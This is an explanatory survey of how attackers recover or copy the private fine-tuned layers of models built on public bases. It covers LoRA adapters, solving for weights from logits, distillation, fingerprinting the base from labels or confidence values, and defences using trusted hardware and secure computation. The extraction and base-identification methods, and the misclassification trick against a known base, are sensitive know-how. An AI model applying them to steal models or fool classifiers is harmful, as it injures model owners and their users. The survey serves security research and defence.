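# Recovering the private fine-tuned layers of a model built on a known base

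## What fine-tuning adds to a public base model

Many private AI models consist of a base model, which anyone can download, and a private part, which is a comparatively small change that a company trained and keeps secret. Together they form the target model that an attacker wants to reproduce. Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its weights, from what the model reveals in use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists model extraction as one of four classes of attack on modern AI systems. The other three unlock protected data, use data to make a model misbehave, and draw training data out of a model.

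An attacker who has the public base model already has most of the target model. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. It depends on how the owner fine-tuned the base, what the attacker can observe, and what counts as success.

### Pre-training, transfer learning and fine-tuning

A neural network is a calculation that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It runs in layers, each of which multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The vectors at the inner layers are called hidden representations of the input. The last layer, the output layer, turns the final hidden representation into one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples.

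*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Language models usually do this by predicting the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the pre-trained model to a particular task or field, often using a much smaller set of examples labelled with the right answers. Transfer learning is the broader term for reusing what a model learned in one round of training as the starting point for another. It works because much of what a network needs to sort insurance claims, such as grammar and the meaning of ordinary words, is also needed to predict text in general.

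Few companies can pay for pre-training on this scale, and renting a model from a leading laboratory can be expensive too. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs drove the gross margin of Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI has published. According to Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, this was Harvey's first in-house model, and the company described its results on complex legal tasks as state of the art. That is Harvey's own assessment, and it appeared in a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but the change in margin is reason enough for other firms to build on published weights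 too.

A company that starts from a public base now gives up little capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models with downloadable weights on a common index and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

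The stronger the public base model, the more of a product's ability is public, and the more its owner's advantage depends on the private fine-tuning. In *VeilTune*, a paper on secure fine-tuning, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that most web services using large language models now adapt a public model by training a small add-on. They treat the add-on as a business asset because it encodes the provider's know-how.

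### The forms of the private part

The smallest change is a new output layer on a frozen base. The owner replaces the old last layer with one trained for the new set of answers and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the final hidden representation has 4,096 numbers and there are ten possible answers, the private part consists of 40,960 weights and ten biases. Everything before the private layer is public, so anyone with the base can compute the exact vector that enters that layer for any input.

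An owner who needs more flexibility can retrain the top layers, those nearest the output, and leave the lower ones frozen. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a baseline that retrains only the last two layers of the language model GPT-2. An attacker can still follow the calculation up to the first private layer, but then has to account for several non-linear steps.

Full fine-tuning starts from the public weights and changes every one of them. The private part therefore has as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3.

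Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid the cost of storing and serving a full set of weights for every task. LoRA belongs to the family of adapters, small sets of trained weights that an owner adds to a frozen base. For a weight matrix W in the base, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + AB^T

where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has k rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. An input vector x takes two routes through the layer. The frozen matrix computes Wx as before. On the other route, B^T squeezes x down to r numbers, A expands these to d numbers, and the layer adds the result to Wx. During training W stays fixed and only A and B change. (Hu and colleagues write the same thing as W0 + BA, with the letters exchanged.)

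The saving is easy to work out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, against the product of those dimensions for the full matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16:

- the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trained numbers
- the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, or about 16.8 million
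- the adapter is therefore 0.78% of the size of the matrix it modifies.

Over a whole model the share can be far smaller, because the owner may adapt only some of the matrices. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models. Quality fell little or not at all. On RoBERTa-base, an older language model, training 0.3 million numbers with LoRA gave an average score of 87.2 on a standard set of language tests, compared with the 86.4 that earlier work had reported for fine-tuning all 125 million.

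Owners can also add small layers between the existing ones, or train a sequence of vectors that the service places in front of every input. Some owners combine methods, for instance a LoRA adapter with a new output layer.

A small private part leaves an attacker fewer unknowns to recover, but the difficulty also depends on where they are in the network. Parameters in an output layer act directly on the scores. When a LoRA adapter is deep inside the network, many later layers mix the effects of its parameters together before they reach the output.

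### What an attacker can observe

Research on model extraction in its present form goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had begun to offer services that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries over the internet, in some cases for a fee. The services returned a precise confidence value along with each answer. For one common type of model, logistic regression, that was enough to solve for the model exactly. Such a model computes the probability of "yes" for an input x of d numbers as

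p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))

with d unknown weights w and one unknown constant b. Rearranging gives log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, a linear equation in the unknowns. Each query supplies one such equation, so d + 1 random queries will almost always determine all d + 1 unknowns. Against models that they had trained in their own Amazon accounts, Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds in one case and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds in another, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

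Extraction still worked for several types of model when the service returned only labels, but it took up to 100 times as many queries. The attacker in these experiments started with no knowledge of the model's weights. Someone who knows the base model has an advantage over that attacker. A new output layer on a frozen base has much the same algebraic form as logistic regression, with the hidden representation replacing the input x.

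Later papers divide the kinds of access more finely. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels, from the label alone to the full logits. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels for classifiers and a parallel four for models that write text, from the logits for every token (a word or piece of a word) down to the finished text. Neither list includes hidden representations or hardware traces. The table below follows an invented restaurant review through a model that sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive.

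| What the attacker sees | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Label or text only | "negative" | Apps and chatbots that show just the answer |
| Top scores | negative, 0.81 | Services that attach a confidence value |
| Full logits | negative 2.1, neutral 0.4, positive −0.9 | Research interfaces and internal tools |
| Hidden representations | a vector of 4,096 numbers | Protocols in which two parties train a model together |
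| Hardware traces | power use, timing, memory activity | Access to the machine, or to a program running on it |

Logits and probabilities carry nearly the same information. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 in the example. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a full list of precise probabilities reveals the logits except for that constant. Much more information is lost when a service rounds the probabilities or returns only the highest.

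Ordinary commercial services rarely expose hidden representations. These matter when a data owner and a model owner fine-tune a model together and exchange intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker can recover an adapter more easily from hidden representations than from logits. Security researchers call hardware traces a side channel. They are physical or incidental effects of a running program, such as its power consumption or memory use, from which an attacker can infer secrets that the program never outputs.

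The kind of access largely determines the method. Vassilev and colleagues divide extraction techniques into three kinds: solving for the weights algebraically, as in the logistic case; training a copy on the target's answers; and using side channels. The algebraic approach needs precise numerical outputs. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, assumed logits at 64-bit precision when they solved for a small network's weights. An attacker who sees only labels can still train a copy, but this takes more queries and the copy is less faithful.

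### Three meanings of recovery

Recovery can mean obtaining the private layers' weights, obtaining a copy that behaves similarly, or learning facts about the private layers, such as their type or rank. Success at one does not imply success at another, and much of the confusion about how exposed fine-tuned models are comes from treating these goals as the same.

Jagielski and colleagues explain that the exact weights of many networks cannot be recovered from their answers, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a neuron and halving all the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reordering the neurons in a layer. Queries can therefore reveal, at most, the group of equivalent networks to which the target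 belongs. A known base removes much of this ambiguity, because the frozen weights around the private part fix the order and scale of the neurons there.

LoRA brings in a freedom of its own, which knowledge of the base does not remove. Let R be any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, and write R^-T for its inverse, transposed. Replace A with AR and B with BR^-T. Then

(AR)(BR^-T)^T = A R R^-1 B^T = AB^T

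and the adapted matrix W' is exactly what it was. The simplest case is rank 1, where A and B are single columns and R is an ordinary number. With A = (2, 4) and B = (3, 1), the product AB^T has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Doubling A to (4, 8) and halving B to (1.5, 0.5) gives the same four numbers. At rank 16 the matrix R has 256 entries, and nearly every choice of them yields a different pair of factors for the same adapter. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of W' could not say which pair the owner trained.

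This does not hinder a thief, because the layer's output depends only on the product AB^T, and a model loaded with any of the equivalent pairs gives the same answers as the original. Owners often add the product into W before deployment so that the model runs faster. Someone who obtains the merged matrix can subtract the public W, factor the difference by standard linear algebra and get a working adapter of the same size. Yao and colleagues therefore leave the factors out of their definition of recovery and compare what an attacker can do with the result.

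Copies that behave like the target can match it more or less closely. The strictest standard is functional equivalence, where the copy and the target give the same output for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this can be infeasible in the worst case. They construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker needs an exponential number of queries just to find the inputs with nonzero output. Because these networks are designed to be hard to copy, the result does not show that a typical fine-tuned model resists extraction. Most attackers would also settle for a copy that matches the target on the inputs that occur in practice.

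An adapter copy is a small file that its holder can attach to the public base, merge into it or try to combine with other adapters. A separate model trained on the target's answers may match those answers equally well, but it can't be used in these ways without further training.

Facts about the private part are the weakest kind of recovery. They include whether the owner used LoRA or another method, which layers changed and roughly what the rank is. Yao and colleagues add lineage, meaning whether two services run the same private adapter. An attacker may learn that a service uses a LoRA adapter of moderate rank and still be unable to reproduce a single one of its answers. Such facts can help to plan an attack or prove that a competitor has taken an adapter, but they are poor evidence that the adapter itself can be recovered.

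### Accuracy and agreement

Two common measures of a copy are accuracy and agreement, which many papers call fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy's answer matches the true label. Agreement is the share on which it matches the target's answer, right or wrong. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) draws this distinction.

Suppose a company's model sorts 100 test letters into complaints and other letters, and gets 80 right. A second model also gets 80 right, but its 20 mistakes are all on letters that the company's model sorted correctly. Both models have 80% accuracy, but they give different answers on 40 letters, so their agreement is 60%. If their mistakes were independent, the expected agreement would be 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A copy that made exactly the same mistakes as the company's model would have 80% accuracy and 100% agreement.

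Which score matters depends on the attacker's motive, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. An attacker bent on theft wants to offer a rival service or stop paying for queries, and so needs an accurate copy, preferably without the target's errors. Reconnaissance, such as looking for ways to get spam past a filter, requires a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

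Two accurate models must agree on most inputs whatever their origin, so high agreement doesn't prove extraction. On a task with two possible answers, two models that are each 95% accurate agree at least 90% of the time. Xie and colleagues allow for this by comparing each extracted adapter with a model that the attacker trains without any information from the target.

There is also a limit to how closely a copy can match its target. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, which was about 90% accurate, assuming the attacker had the target's own training data and settings. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Using the same random starting weights and order of examples raised this only to 93.7%, because small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic still changed the course of training. When neither was matched, agreement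 on random-noise inputs was only about 60%. These networks started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how closely a copy can follow its target when both start from the same pre-trained base.

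## Three views of how exposed the private part is

Some researchers think a known base makes theft easy, because the attacker starts with nearly the whole model and has only a small change left to learn. Others think the base helps the attacker only under narrow conditions, and is otherwise no improvement on ordinary distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Designers of protected hardware and cryptographic protocols think the small change also helps the owner, because a small secret is easier to hide. These views can overlap, and several researchers think both that private parts are easy to steal today and that owners could hide them.

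### A known base makes theft cheap

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, suggested that the properties that make pre-training useful to a model's owner also make the fine-tuned model easier to extract. Their attacker fine-tunes BERT, a public language model, on the target's answers. BERT has already learned English, so it only has to learn the task from those answers, and even random sequences of words worked as queries. Krishna and colleagues call the attack an exploit "only made feasible by the shift towards transfer learning methods".

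Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, apply the argument to adapters. They write the copy as

F'(x) = F_base(x) + ΔF'(x)

where F_base is the public base, ΔF' is the attacker's own adapter and the plus sign stands for combining the two. The attacker adjusts only the adapter until the copy's answers differ as little as possible from the target's. That leaves far fewer numbers to search for than the full set of weights. With a different base, the new adapter also has to make up for the difference between the two bases, which is a harder task. Wang and colleagues contrast their approach with traditional extraction, which they say trains a copy from scratch. That contrast is too sharp, because attacks on image classifiers were already starting from public pre-trained models in 2019. What is new is that the attacker has the same base and an adapter of the same small size.

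When fine-tuning updates every layer, the attacker no longer has the advantage of fewer unknowns to recover. Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues argue in *Decepticon* that the base still exposes the weights. Owners fine-tune in small steps, with only a few passes through the data, because larger changes could make the model forget what it learned in pre-training. The weights therefore stay close to their public starting values, which Al Rafi and colleagues call "an unavoidable side-effect of transfer learning". An attacker who can read weights through a hardware leak could identify the base first and then read only the weights that matter most.

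Xie and colleagues extend the argument to any number that a system reveals. Suppose an attacker sees a value o = g(x; θ), where x is an input the attacker chose and θ is the private adapter. Because the base is public, the attacker can compute g for any adapter, and so can search for the one that minimises

Σ ‖g(x; θ̂) − o‖²

where θ̂ is the attacker's guess and the sum runs over everything the attacker has seen. If the system reveals less, each observation carries less information, but the attacker still has something to fit.

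### The base helps only under narrow conditions

Sceptics ask what an attacker needs besides the base model. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) examined this question early on in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* They tested Knockoff nets, then the leading attack on large image classifiers. The attacker sends the target model a large collection of ordinary photographs, which can be unrelated to its task, and records the full list of probabilities it returns for each one. The attacker then fine-tunes a public pre-trained model on the results.

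Atli and colleagues made five targets by fine-tuning ResNet34, a public image model. To copy each one, their attacker also started from a pre-trained ResNet34 and sent the target 100,000 photographs. The copy of a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8% accuracy, against 98.1% for the target, and the copy of a classifier for 200 bird species reached 70.9%, against 77.2%. The attack did worst on a classifier that graded eye disease from retina scans, where the copy reached 53.5%, against 71.1%.

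They then tried to copy a small network trained from scratch on traffic signs. The copy's accuracy fell to 54.5%, although the target's was 91.5%. When the attacker instead used a different pre-trained model from the owner's, the copy of the original traffic-sign classifier still reached 90.1%. It therefore seems to matter more that both sides use a pre-trained base than that they use the same one. However, the small network also differed from ResNet34 in depth and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

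Another test used only a label instead of the probabilities. The table gives accuracies from these separate runs, so some figures differ from those above.

| Target's task | Possible answers | Target | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
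| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of possible answers, since a label reveals less when there are many. This fits the two largest cases, but the copy of the ten-answer classifier lost 17.5 points, while the copy of the traffic-sign classifier lost less than one. The choice of queries also mattered. When the attacker sent retina scans to the other four targets, the copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate.

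Unrelated photographs are also easy to spot. Atli and colleagues trained a filter that caught at least 93% of the attack's queries for four of the five targets, while wrongly flagging at most 7% of legitimate ones. But an attacker who knows the task can collect relevant pictures, and those queries would look like a customer's. Atli and colleagues argued, but did not test, that a realistic attacker of this kind could extract complex models undetected. Their answer was closer to "real threat", although later sceptics have followed their method of checking the conditions one by one.

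Krishna and colleagues later found that hiding the probabilities hardly hindered the attacker on text tasks with two or three possible answers. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) studied how the choice of base affects the attack. Their attacker saw only labels, sent 5,000 queries and trained a new last layer on ViT-L/16, a large public image model. When the owner had also trained a new last layer on ViT-L/16, the copy agreed with the target on 94.28% of test images of animals and vehicles. When the owner had used the older and smaller ResNet-18, agreement was 73.20%. Raj and Varma conclude that owners face a choice between accuracy and protection from theft.

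Differences in accuracy alone may explain much of that gap. The ViT-L/16 target was 97.61% accurate and its copy 94.53%, and those accuracies guarantee at least 92% agreement. The ResNet-18 target was only 80.74% accurate. Also, on the set of 256 everyday objects, a target built on one of the older models was slightly easier to copy than targets built on the two smaller models of the newer type.

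The need for relevant data also raises doubt about whether copying a model saves an attacker much money. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, found that an attacker's supply of data like the target's own matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. In their example, commercial services would label a standard set of 60,000 small pictures for $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who has no relevant pictures and uses 20 million synthetic queries instead saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 relevant pictures can build a working copy using only the target's answers to those pictures. But people would label all 3,000 for $120, at the commercial rate of four cents each, so using the target saves this attacker very little.

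Shafran and colleagues therefore consider the practical threat "often exaggerated". This is persuasive where labels are cheap, but a firm that has paid lawyers or doctors to write the answers in its training examples has more to lose.

Yao and colleagues give the fullest sceptical account of adapters. They split an attack's chance of success into a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(S) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(I | A, M) × P(C | A, M, I)

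Here A means that the attacker's local base matches the one in service. M means that the attacker's method covers this type of private part, or at least flags it as unfamiliar. I means that the service's outputs preserve the signal, and C means that the attacker achieves the goal, such as a working copy. As an illustration, if every factor were 80%, the attack would succeed 41% of the time. An experiment in which the first three conditions are already met measures only C.

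In practice, an outsider may be unable to confirm even that the bases match, because the owner may have compressed the weights, moved to a newer version or added hidden instructions. Free text makes the comparison harder still, because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. Once the target and the base have written different words, their scores for the next word differ because of the text as well as the adapter.

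Even when all the conditions hold, a method designed for adapters has to beat distillation at the same number of queries. Queries the attacker uses to find the adapter's type and rank are not available for copying its behaviour, and Yao and colleagues found no overall saving. They tested one method, which only compares outputs passively, so a better one might succeed.

Yao and colleagues' result is also compatible with the claim that theft is cheap. They ask whether a special technique for adapters improves on distillation, while Krishna and colleagues argue that pre-training helps the attacker. Krishna and colleagues' attack is itself distillation that starts the copy from a public model. A public base could make theft much cheaper even if adapter techniques add nothing to distillation.

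### A small secret is easier to hide

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. Running a whole language model inside one is slow, but the owner of a fine-tuned model does not need to hide the public base. Cai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, argue that specialist knowledge is valuable but often compact. An owner can therefore keep it in an adapter inside the TEE and run the base on an ordinary graphics processor. In the earlier rank-16 example, the TEE would do less than 1% of the layer's arithmetic. However, intermediate results have to move between the two processors, and Cai and colleagues warn that these transfers can become the main delay.

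The owner of a separate adapter can also withdraw it from a service by destroying the protected copy, whereas full fine-tuning spreads the knowledge through all the weights.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Privacy Left Outside* that private weights must be separated from public ones before training. Earlier schemes fine-tuned a whole model and then picked some of its weights or layers to protect. By then, private information could be anywhere in the model, and an attacker could combine the exposed weights with the public base. Zhang and colleagues instead leave the base unchanged, train small additional pieces and put all of those in the TEE, because they agree that a public base makes partly exposed models easy to steal.

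Other designers disguise the private weights and send them to the faster processor. If W is a private matrix and R a random one, the TEE could release W + R, receive x(W + R) for an input x, and subtract xR. This hides W well, but computing xR takes as much work as computing xW. A disguise that takes less work needs a simpler structure, such as columns in a different order. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the simple disguises in use leave traces which an attacker can match against the public base. They propose stronger disguises but do not claim that these are secure against every attack. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) avoid the need for a disguise by running the base and the adapter together inside a TEE, which makes answers slower.

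Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, and so without trusting one machine to keep the secret. Cai and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models, because the parties have to exchange many messages for each word the model writes. A public base removes some of that cost. Suppose two parties hold random-looking shares x₀ and x₁ that add up to x. Since W is public, each party can multiply its own share by W, and

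Wx₀ + Wx₁ = Wx

without a single message. The parties still have to communicate for the non-linear steps and for products of two secret values.

Xie and colleagues build on this in VeilTune, which trains an adapter entirely within MPC. Earlier secure fine-tuning protocols let the data owner see hidden representations or logits, on the grounds that neither is the adapter itself. Xie and colleagues reject that reasoning because they think the adapter is easy to steal, and a safe protocol can't reveal any values if each one helps an attacker fit the adapter.

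Even when the weights are hidden, a customer can train a copy on the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues say they do not try to prevent this. They aim to give an attacker who owns the device no advantage over one who sees only labels, so the value of their protection depends on how much an attacker can do with labels.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

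- Can an attacker identify the base? The arguments for cheap theft assume so. An owner who could conceal the base would take away much of the attacker's head start.
- Can an attacker solve for the private weights? The answer may differ between a new output layer and an adapter deep inside the network.
- Does training a copy on the same base beat ordinary distillation? If it does not, concealing the base gains the owner little, and limits on queries and answers matter more.
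- Do the base's weights give away the fine-tuned ones? This matters most after full fine-tuning, and for schemes that expose some of the private weights or a disguised version of them.
- Can the owner hide the private part at a bearable cost? If so, even very cheap methods of reading or reconstructing weights lose much of their force, and the main remaining risk is a copy trained on the answers.

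## Can an attacker find out which base model was used?

Attacks that exploit a known base need a local copy of it, so the attacker must first work out which model to download. For image classifiers that add a new output layer to a frozen base, researchers have reliably identified the base with tens or hundreds of queries. Language models are harder to test, but the companies that build on them often reveal which base they used.

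### Identification from confidence values

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues identified the bases of image classifiers that returned a confidence value for each answer. They call the base the teacher and the target the student, and later papers often use the same names. They assume the attacker has a list of candidate bases, which is realistic when a cloud service offers its customers only a few.

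The logits that the target computes for an image x are

S(x) = W·T(x) + b

where T(x) is the hidden representation from the frozen base, and W and b are the private weights and biases of the new output layer. For each candidate base, the attacker adjusts the pixels of an image until the candidate turns it into a hidden representation of almost all zeros. If the target uses that base, W·T(x) vanishes and only b is left. The biases turn out to be nearly equal, so the target spreads its confidence almost evenly over the possible answers. If the target uses another base, T(x) is not zero and the target usually favours one or two answers strongly.

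Wang and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly confidence was spread across the answers. A value of 0 means all answers get equal confidence, and a value near 1 means one answer gets nearly all of it. They built seven targets, each on a different base, and tried ten crafted images per candidate. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was the true base and at least 0.443 when it was not. The test also distinguished two versions of Google's InceptionV3 that had the same architecture but different weights.

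The method failed when the owner had retrained more than the output layer. For two such targets, which classified traffic signs and flowers, the coefficient was always above 0.839. An attacker who gets high values for every candidate can't tell whether the true base is missing from the list or the owner retrained some of its layers.

Once Wang and colleagues had identified the base model, they could make the target model misclassify inputs without knowing its private weights. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a cat as a dog. The attacker uses the public base to change the cat picture very slightly, until its hidden representation resembles that of a dog picture. The private output layer then receives nearly the same vector as it would for the dog picture, so it gives the same answer, whatever its weights are.

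To test this under realistic conditions, Wang and colleagues trained their own targets by following tutorials from Google, Microsoft and the makers of PyTorch, a programming library. They identified the base of every target with a new output layer, and the altered images then succeeded in 96.5% of cases against the Google target, 99.4% against the Microsoft target and 88.0% against the PyTorch target. They also attacked a fully fine-tuned PyTorch target whose base they already knew, and succeeded in 87.4% of cases. They think this worked because the short, gentle training had hardly changed the weights. Knowing the base can therefore still help an attacker after full fine-tuning, even though the zero-vector test is unlikely to identify it.

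### Identification from labels alone

A service can block the zero-vector test by returning only a label. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that needs only the label. It uses pairs of images that look different to a person but have nearly the same hidden representation in one candidate base.

The attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and a candidate base F. Starting from plain grey, an optimisation procedure takes 30,000 small steps towards a second image x′ that minimises

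‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

which is the distance between the two hidden representations. The result often looks like abstract noise. If the candidate itself labels x and x′ differently, the attacker discards the pair and makes another. All this happens on the attacker's own computer, and the finished pairs work against any number of targets.

The attacker then sends both images to the target. If the target uses the candidate base, its output layer receives almost the same vector twice and should return the same label twice. The pair counts as a match even if the label is wrong. For example, a target that sorts handwritten digits might label both a photograph of an aeroplane and its noisy partner as a 7. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest share of matching pairs, but if that share is below a cut-off, the attacker concludes that the base is not on the list. For a target with c possible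 labels, the cut-off was the larger of 0.3 and 1.5/c, so a target with two labels had to match on at least 75% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 126 targets, built from seven candidate bases and trained on six tasks with the base frozen. The table shows how often they identified the correct base. The last column gives the results of a stricter version of the test, explained below, that used photographs as the starting images.

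| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, starting from photographs | Correct, starting from random noise | Answers accepted by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7% | 19.8% | 0 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 95.2% | 50.8% | 32 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 97.6% | 57.1% | 97 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 62.7% | 125 of 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65.1% | 126 of 126 |

Random noise worked badly because targets often gave the same label to every noisy image, which made every pair match regardless of the base. Targets with few possible labels also produced false matches. When the task was to tell dogs from cats, pairs made for the base VGG19 matched on 66% to 86% of tries against targets built on the closely related VGG16. When there were 100 possible labels, they matched on only 4% to 13% of tries.

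The stricter version therefore ignores all matches on the most common label and requires at least seven other matches before it accepts an answer. Every answer it accepted was correct, including the 41 with random noise at 100 pairs. But the threshold of seven only guards against a target that labels unfamiliar images at random, and does not guarantee that the method won't confuse two related bases.

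The 126 targets all used a base on the attacker's list. Chen and colleagues also tested 18 targets built on GoogLeNet, which was not on the list, and 36 networks trained from scratch. The attack correctly found no match for 13 of the GoogLeNet targets and 31 of the networks trained from scratch, but it wrongly named a base for the other five in each group. An attacker with an incomplete list therefore has a substantial chance of starting with the wrong model.

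The attack's accuracy also depended on how much of the base the owner kept. It still identified all 126 bases when the owner had discarded the last block of layers, but only 83 when the last two blocks were gone. The later layers seem to hold most of what distinguishes one base from another, since early layers in many networks detect similar edges and textures. Fine-tuning more blocks generally lowered accuracy too. The bases with the largest drops contained batch normalisation, which rescales hidden representations using running averages that shift when training continues on new data.

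An owner can also deliberately interfere with the test. In a trial with 21 targets, Chen and colleagues randomly cropped and resized each incoming image, which cut the number of correct identifications from 21 to 13 and the targets' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. They also tried retraining each whole model to make its hidden representations differ from the base model's. This cut correct identifications to seven without lowering average accuracy, which was 79.1%, but it takes much more computation than training an output layer.

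### Tests for language models

Chen and colleagues expected their strategy to work for language models but did not try it. The strategy is harder to apply to text because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can with a pixel, and because two models can give the same answer in different words. Tests for language models therefore check for behaviors that survive fine-tuning.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the first token that two models produce after the same short, random prompt. They avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model continues in the same way. If f is the suspected base, g the target and x₁ to x_T the prompts, their measure of similarity is

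μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

No fixed value of μ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore also compares g with a set of control models, and f is identified as the base only if it is significantly more similar to g than every control is. Suppose g agrees with f on 52% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. That 12-point gap could easily be luck with 50 prompts, but with 3,000 it is more than nine times the standard error.

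Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of models from the public repository Hugging Face, which together included nearly 500 derived models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the bases they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. When they chose more informative prompts, 500 prompts gave similar results. The choice of controls was critical. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct identifications fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the more varied one.

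Using more prompts revealed more true relationships but also produced more false ones, because the test began to detect similarities with other causes, such as overlapping training data. Heavy fine-tuning on large and diverse data can erase a model's resemblance to its true base, which can make the test miss the relationship. None of the models tested had more than four billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for the much larger bases behind leading products.

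Customers usually see a chatbot rather than a model that simply continues text, and this difference also affects how well tests can identify the base. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared 14 source models with other public models from seven lineages. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, distilled and quantised versions (quantising stores the weights at lower precision). With the threshold set to allow false matches for 1% of unrelated pairs, four earlier tests, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found only 7% to 19% of the related pairs. They did especially badly when the source was a plain pre-trained model and the suspect was a chat model. When both models received plain text without chat formatting, the best result from the earlier tests rose to 81.6%.

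Stemma reduces this dependence on wording by using multiple-choice questions. For each source model, it selects 40 questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly, choosing the same answer regardless of the order of the options. Unrelated models must also rarely choose that answer. An unusual mistake shared by two models is better evidence of ancestry than a shared correct answer, which many models would give. In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its base on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model from the same company did so on 10.

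Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at the 1% threshold, and 93.5% in a separate set where the same models ran with different system prompts, retrieved documents or sampling settings. The 87.8% figure combines light and heavy changes, so detection may be weaker after the heaviest ones. Building the questions requires logits from the source model, but the suspect model only has to answer in text. Anyone who has downloaded an open base can compute its logits.

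*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes ZeroPrint, a test that measures how a model's responses change when a prompt is reworded. ZeroPrint was one of the four earlier tests that did poorly in the Stemma comparison. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a method that builds new probes from the target's responses instead of using a fixed list, and reports better results than earlier tests under varied system prompts and sampling settings.

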